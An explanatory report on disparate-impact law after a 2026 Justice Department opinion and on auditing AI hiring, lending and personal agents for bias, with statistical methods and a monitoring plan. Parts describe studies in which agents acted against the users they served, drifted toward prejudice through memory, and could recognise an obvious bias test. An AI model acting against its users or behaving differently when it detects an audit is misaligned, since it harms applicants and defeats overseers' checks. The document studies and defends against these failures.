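Defenders of disparate-impact law argue that a neutral rule can exclude qualified workers even if nobody meant it to. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) gives unnecessary degree requirements, limits on commuting distance and AI résumé reviews as examples. The hospital program that used medical costs as a proxy for illness is a good example outside employment, because its bias came to light only when researchers measured it.

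Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that if a disparity alone can get an employer into legal trouble, the safest response is to hire and promote by group, which is itself discrimination. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with six of 19 Black candidates. The impact ratio was 0.54, although the gap falls just short of statistical significance (a z-score of about 1.9). All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

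The Court ruled 5–4 that the city had broken Title VII by acting because of race. To justify its action, the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case, for example because the exam was not job-related or because the city had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory test. A low ratio alone was not enough. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law itself violates the Constitution. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in a separate opinion that the conflict between the two "will be waged sooner or later".

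*Ricci* shows that the pressure on employers is real, but one case can't show how common it is, and the Office of Legal Counsel offers no data on how often employers respond by favouring a group. The office also argues that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. That is probably true if tiny differences count, but it is a weak argument against measuring at all, because a sensible tolerance would exclude such differences.

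The two sides agree on more than the rhetoric suggests. The table infers their positions on common audit practices from their legal arguments.

| Practice | Defenders of disparate-impact law | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Matched applications that differ only in a name | Useful evidence of unequal treatment | Consistent with its focus on intent |
| Comparing selection rates | A large gap should make the employer justify the practice | One piece of evidence of intent, not enough alone |
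| Proving that a test predicts job performance | The employer's job once a gap appears | Usually unnecessary, since tests are presumed job-related |
| Replacing a model to narrow a gap | Expected if the alternative serves the business well | Expected only if the alternative is equally effective and costs no more |
| Different cut-offs for different groups | Unlawful for employment tests since 1991 | Unlawful |

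The hardest case is replacing a model. The office considers a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But it treats an employer's refusal to use an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact as possible evidence of discrimination. An employer choosing between two equally accurate models could therefore worry about either choice.

An employer that compares models before release and applies the chosen one to every applicant in the same way may be legally safer than one that changes scores after seeing who did well. In *Ricci*, the Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. The city's mistake was to discard results after people had studied for the exam and passed.

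Measuring bias can also help people who worry about discrimination against majority groups. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that majority-group plaintiffs don't face a higher burden of proof under Title VII's ban on disparate treatment. Several recent audits found that language models favoured Black or female candidates, and a white or male applicant could use such evidence in court.

### Whether audit records help or hurt

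Audit records can support two opposite claims against an employer. If an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.70 and the employer does nothing, a rejected applicant can use the report to show that the employer knew about the disparity. If the employer responds by favouring the disadvantaged group, someone from another group can use the same report to show that the employer acted because of race or sex.

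The second risk has grown. Guidelines from 1979 gave employers some protection if they found a disparity in their own practices and took group-conscious steps to correct it. The EEOC has withdrawn those guidelines, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion could also make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

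Not keeping records is also risky, because private lawsuits and state laws remain, and an employer that has never examined its tool will struggle to show that the tool measures anything relevant to the job. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, a law firm's advice to employers, recommends that they continue to document why their screening practices are necessary. California requires employers to keep the system's data anyway, so the main effect of skipping an audit there is that the other side's expert will be the first to analyse the data in a lawsuit.

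An employer can ask its lawyers to commission the audit, which may keep the analysis confidential. But that confidentiality doesn't cover the underlying hiring decisions, and an employer that wants to use the audit in its defence generally has to disclose it.

An employer in a state such as California probably lowers its overall risk by keeping records if it acts on what it finds. A useful record would include the model version, the selection rates for each job, the evidence that the criteria predict performance, and the reason for each change. If the employer drops an input because it doesn't predict performance, a record of that reason helps against both kinds of claim. A record of a disparity that the employer ignored for a year could be worse than no record.

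## Auditing agents that act, 2025 and 2026

The record of a screening tool's decision can consist of just an application and a score, but an agent takes more steps. A hiring agent might search the web for an applicant's past work, read its notes on earlier cases and ask for another document before it recommends anyone. It can treat groups differently at any of these steps and still make balanced decisions.

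Suppose a lending agent approves 40% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, but first asks 30% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white applicants for more documents. If each request adds ten days, Black applicants wait two days longer on average. The impact ratio for approvals is 1 and does not reflect this delay.

Bias can enter through search. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reports that Britain's data protection regulator audited recruitment software in 2024 and found products with filters for protected traits. The user's own data can also mislead an agent. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read a user's inbox and then recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes, and found that an agent could act against the user's interests even when instructed to serve them. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift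 in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with and without a biased personal memory, to see whether the memory changes the values the agent sends to the tool. These last two studies were designed to provoke failures, so they are better evidence of which failures are possible than of how often they occur.

### Rerunning one step at a time

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, define a way to find the step where a disparity enters, which they call trace replay. A trace is the saved record of what an agent received and did in one case. The auditor changes only the demographic cue that enters one step, runs the agent again and measures how much its action changes. The disparity at step c is

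Δ_c = E[δ(a_g, a_g₀)],

where a_g is the action when the cue signals group g, a_g₀ is the action for a reference group, and E is the average over cases. The function δ can be a difference in scores, or it can be 1 if the decision flips and 0 if it doesn't.

To test how a hiring agent searches, for example, the auditor changes the applicant's name in the search step's input and compares the queries the agent writes. To test the final decision, the auditor restores the original search results and changes the name only in the last step. If the queries differ but the final step treats both names alike, the auditor looks for the cause in the search step.

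Trace replay needs much fuller records than a table of decisions. The auditor needs the exact text that each step received, the versions of the model and prompt, the settings, the contents of the agent's memory at each step, and every response from a tool. Web pages change, so the auditor has to give the agent saved copies. If a new name leads the agent to search for something else, no saved copy of the results will exist, and the auditor must either run the new search live or stop the replay.

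Replay is also inexact. Morla and colleagues sent the same request three times to a model on their own computer, using the setting that should make it most predictable, and got two different actions. An auditor therefore has to rerun each case unchanged as well as with a new name. Suppose a new name flips the decision in 14 of 200 cases, while an unchanged rerun flips it in 10. Those rates, 7% and 5%, are close, but the direction of the flips can still reveal a bias. If 12 of the 14 flips go against the Black name and two go in its favour, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 80.

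### AgentFairBench and its noise floor

Morla and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whole decisions rather than separate steps. They invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and gave each profile six names, signalling a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman. Each model returned a decision and a score, such as a quality rating from 0 to 100 for a job applicant. The team collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older Meta model that anyone can download.

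A model may give the same application a slightly different score each time, so the researchers needed a noise floor, the difference that chance alone would produce. In an early draft, they estimated it from the difference between two runs of the same profile. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six groups was about 2.4 times as large, so they concluded that the disparity was substantial. But the highest and lowest of six numbers are normally further apart than two numbers, even if all of them come from the same source.

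To see how much further, let F(x) be the chance that a score is at most x, and take k scores with no true difference between groups. A value x lies between the lowest and highest scores unless all k scores fall on the same side of it. They are all at or below x with probability F(x)^k, and all above x with probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up what remains over every x gives the expected range:

E(R_k) = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx.

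If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then F(x) = x and the integral, which gives the expected range of k scores, is 1 − 2/(k + 1). That is 1/3 for two scores and 5/7 for six, a ratio of 2.14. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, a ratio of 2.25. When σ is 3 points, the expected range is therefore 3.4 points for two runs and 7.6 for six. An auditor who compared these ranges without adjusting for the number of runs would find bias in a fair model.

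Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model returns yes for a borderline profile 10% of the time, whatever the name, two runs will differ 18% of the time, but six runs will give mixed answers 47% of the time.

The remedy is to compare the six groups with six repeated runs of one version. Morla and colleagues simulated such sets of six from their repeated calls. Of 40 combinations of model, field and instructions, 32 exceeded the noise floor under the old comparison and 10 under the corrected one. Most of those ten came from the Llama model, which often repeats itself so exactly that its noise floor is close to zero and the ratio means little.

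### Small differences in hiring

The range can also miss a small bias that recurs in every profile. If noise is 8 points and one group always scores 2 points too low, the range for any single profile will hardly change. But a group's average score over 24 profiles with two runs each varies by only about 1.2 points, so a steady 2-point penalty starts to show.

The researchers therefore added a second test, which shuffles the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checks how often chance produces a gap this large between the groups' average scores. After a correction for 34 tests, four results remained significant, all in hiring.

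| Model and instructions | Range compared with noise floor | Adjusted p-value | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, decide directly | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Llama, decide directly | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Fable, imagine a debate first | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet, imagine a debate first | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.88 |

White-male names scored lowest in all four cases, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. This agrees with several of the name tests on language models described earlier, but it is weak evidence about the direction of any bias. Black-male names came last by a larger margin, 4.5 points, in a result that narrowly missed significance. Each group also had only five names, so the design can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name.

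Only Sonnet's direct decisions failed the four-fifths rule. Across 24 profiles with two runs each, it advanced 24 of 48 applications with white-male names (50%) and 31 of 48 with Black-female names (65%). Advancing one more application with a white-male name would have raised the ratio of the two rates above 0.80.

The test found no significant effect in lending or triage. With 12 profiles and three runs each, it would have detected a penalty of 0.8 standard deviations of noise about nine times in ten, but a penalty of 0.5 only about half the time. The triage results are even weaker evidence because triage ranks patients by urgency and doesn't turn them away, as a clinician who reviewed the profiles pointed out.

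No tool ran in any of these tests. In one condition the model could say that it wanted more information, but it had to decide without getting any. Haiku made such a request in 10 of 60 hiring decisions for Black-female names and 5 of 60 for white-female names, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If those were the true rates, an auditor would need about 240 decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the debate between an advocate and a sceptic, one model wrote both parts in a single call. Disparities didn't generally grow as the instructions became more elaborate, but this is weak evidence about how an agent that actually searches, remembers or consults other agents would behave.

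### Panels of models

Discussion between models can change a disparity unpredictably. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) formed panels of three different language models and had them predict which bank customers would default and which people earned more than $50,000. The models saw one another's answers and reasons and revised their own until they agreed, for up to five rounds. In one format they responded to the discussion from the start, and in the other each first drafted an answer independently. The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three of the panels that predicted income.

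| Models | Each model alone | Panel, open discussion | Panel, drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first panel was less even-handed than any of its members, and the second was more even-handed than any of its own. Across all 20 panels, the typical change was a small improvement on most measures, but in extreme cases a gap grew about tenfold.

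The tenfold figure may make the effect sound worse than it is, because Madigan and colleagues divided each change by the original gap, so a rise from 0.2 points to 2 points counts as tenfold. The income tests also used only 488 people. If a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, four more mistakes about women would move the accuracy gap by about 2.5 points, roughly the change in the first panel. The experiments therefore don't establish how often discussion makes bias worse, but they give a lender good reason to test the whole panel, because no one could have predicted these results from three separate audits.

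### Past scores and lasting memory

An agent that keeps records of people can let an old judgement influence a new one. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, found signs of this in software that grades call-centre workers. The "agents" in the title are the human workers, whose scores can affect their pay and promotion. The researchers had 18 language models answer questions about 3,000 real transcripts, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. They then changed details that should not matter, such as the worker's name, religious expressions or job title, without changing the substance of the conversation.

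The main measure was the flip rate, the percentage of matched pairs in which the answer changed. It ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across models. Adding information about the worker's past performance had the largest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little, and the most accurate models weren't always the fairest. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, including those from a model's ordinary inconsistency, so these figures don't show that any group did worse overall. But if an earlier score was biased and the model sees it, that bias can affect the worker again.

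Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, followed agents with long-term memory over 100 exchanges with a simulated user. The user asked exam questions, and in some runs the researchers added prejudiced remarks to 10%, 20% or 30% of the questions. After every 20 exchanges, they asked the agent to make decisions about people who differed in only one trait, such as race, age or religion. The agent could read its memory during these tests but couldn't add to it, so the audit didn't change what the agent remembered.

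Among the six models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly stable. The user's prejudice had more effect on large downloadable models such as DeepSeek-V3.1. It had little effect on a very small Llama model, perhaps because that model used its memory less. When the remarks concerned only one trait, the disparity for other traits still increased in 70% of comparisons. About half would have increased by chance, so prejudice about one group seems to have affected decisions about others.

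A general instruction to stay neutral had limited effect. It worked better to have a second model, with no memory of its own, label biased memories before the agent used them. With one memory system, the spread between groups' average scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 grew by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale after 80 exchanges. Labels from a capable model cut that growth to 2.55 points, but labels from the small Llama model didn't reduce it. Ma and colleagues chose how much prejudice to inject, so the experiment doesn't show how fast bias builds up with ordinary users. Still, it means that an audit of a fresh copy may be a poor guide to the same agent after six months of use.

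### Five hundred everyday scenarios

Most audits look at jobs, loans and medical care, but personal agents also book appointments and buy lunch. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for bias across everyday life. It builds on a method from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025), which gives a model personas from different groups and compares what the personas do.

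The team took 268 activities from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices. It then invented 20 people from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and role-played each person's choice. In one scenario, a person with a spreading rash could book a clinic visit through an app or phone a smaller clinic. Eighteen of the 20 Asian personas chose the app, and none of the Native American or Pacific Islander personas did.

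The search found 506 scenarios with a significant difference, but it can't show how common such differences are, because it discarded scenarios in which the groups behaved alike and gave GPT-5.4 up to three tries for each activity and trait. With three tries at an uncorrected 5% test, up to 14% of searches would succeed by chance even if the model had no bias. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the cases, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max put the groups in the same order in more than 90% of the 306 scenarios they repeated. However, both models used the personas that GPT-5.4 had written, so they may have been reproducing its stereotypes.

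The atlas also tests how a model portrays groups, which is different from how it treats users. A model that plays a Native American character as someone who prefers the telephone may not assume the same of a Native American customer. If it did, the harm could add up. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that texts a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, which leaves the user with less evidence for a later complaint. The study did not include any real users of such an agent.

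The researchers then asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved review. Participants saw two at a time and made 8,010 choices. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But when the choices were pooled, 70 cases still stood out as clearly higher or lower priority, against about 17 expected by chance. People gave more weight to high stakes and to groups whose members all acted alike. The size of the disparity mattered only for political ideology.

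Some participants excused a disparity because they believed the stereotype. When a stranger tried the door handle, 16 of 20 female personas set off a siren, compared with 3 of 20 male personas. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was realistic. A crowd can help auditors notice cases they would otherwise overlook, but its ranking is a poor basis for deciding which disparities are acceptable.

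### Evidence from agents in use

None of these studies is a long-run bias audit of a deployed agent. Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 works on AI in recruitment and found much more evidence about matching and ranking candidates than about the steps an agent takes or what happens to people in the long run.

Three studies come close to a bias audit of an agent that acts, but each lacks something important. A Danish job site used a recommendation tool for 17 months, covering 41,390 jobs, but the researchers measured only whether recruiters used it and completed their tasks. An experiment by Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to different kinds of interview. AI voice interviews led to 12% more offers than human interviews, and 18% more people started work and stayed at least a month. These are real outcomes from a system that acts, but the overall gains don't show whether every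 group benefited. The audit of Barcelona's employment agency covered five years and compared groups, but it couldn't separate the software's effect from the staff's.

### A monitoring plan for a hiring agent

Suppose an employer receives applications from 300 men and 300 women a month. Its agent reads each application, searches for published work, may ask for one more document, keeps notes and recommends whom to interview. The figures below are illustrative and show how the parts fit together.

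For every application, the employer logs everything needed for a replay, along with the recommendation, how long the agent took and any change a recruiter made. It stores applicants' race and sex separately, where the agent can't read them. It keeps the records long enough to compare recommendations with job performance a year or more later.

| When | What the employer runs | What stops the agent |
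|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the model, prompt or tools | Matched applications with six kinds of name, and a replay of 200 saved cases | A gap in scores that could exceed 3 points, or flips that mostly go against one group, blocks the new version |
| Every month | The same matched applications with a copy of the agent's current memory | A failure makes the employer restore the last memory that passed |
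| Every day | Twenty fixed applications | A clear shift in scores suggests an unannounced change, and the agent waits for a full test |
| All the time | Sequential tests of interview rates and requests for documents | An alarm hands all decisions to recruiters |
| All the time | A check that the logs are complete | More than 1% of decisions that nobody can reconstruct |

Showing that every gap is below 3 points takes more matched applications than detecting a penalty. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each, which would detect a penalty of half a standard deviation of noise about 97% of the time. Each group's average then comes from 108 runs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 6 × √(2/108) = 0.82 points. An equivalence test passes only if the observed gap is below 3 − 1.645 × 0.82, or about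 1.7 points. With six groups, at least one gap would exceed that limit about a third of the time, even if the agent were perfectly fair.

With 72 profiles, the test takes 1,296 runs, the limit rises to about 2.1 points, and a fair agent fails less than 1% of the time. Morla and colleagues paid about $2.20 for 1,080 single calls to Haiku, so even if each run of the full agent cost 50 times as much as one call, the test would cost about $130. Half the profiles should be new each time. Since models can recognise an obvious bias test, the employer should send the six versions separately, among ordinary applications, and stop the agent from saving notes about them.

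The live tests are slower. Suppose the employer wants an alarm when the impact ratio for interviews is below 0.90, and the agent recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.80. With the best fixed bet and the average growth rate, the betting test would need about 2,400 pairs, or eight months of applications. The plan therefore relies on matched applications before each release, but live data are still necessary because invented profiles may not resemble the people who apply. The test could detect a disparity in document requests sooner. If the agent asks 10% of men and 15% of women for documents, and the employer tolerates no gap, the test would need about 520 pairs, or less than two months of applications.

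After an alarm, the agent can keep preparing files while recruiters make the decisions. According to Zhao and Wei, the job site Indeed made a similar change to a tool that applies for jobs on people's behalf. It paused the mode that sent applications automatically and kept the one in which users check them first, although it cited user feedback rather than bias as the reason. Someone outside the team that built the agent should decide when it may resume making decisions.

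The employer also has to deal with the decisions the agent has already made. In the document-request example, the agent would have asked roughly 26 more women than men for documents by the time of the alarm. The logs list everyone it asked, so recruiters can contact those who never replied and reconsider their applications.
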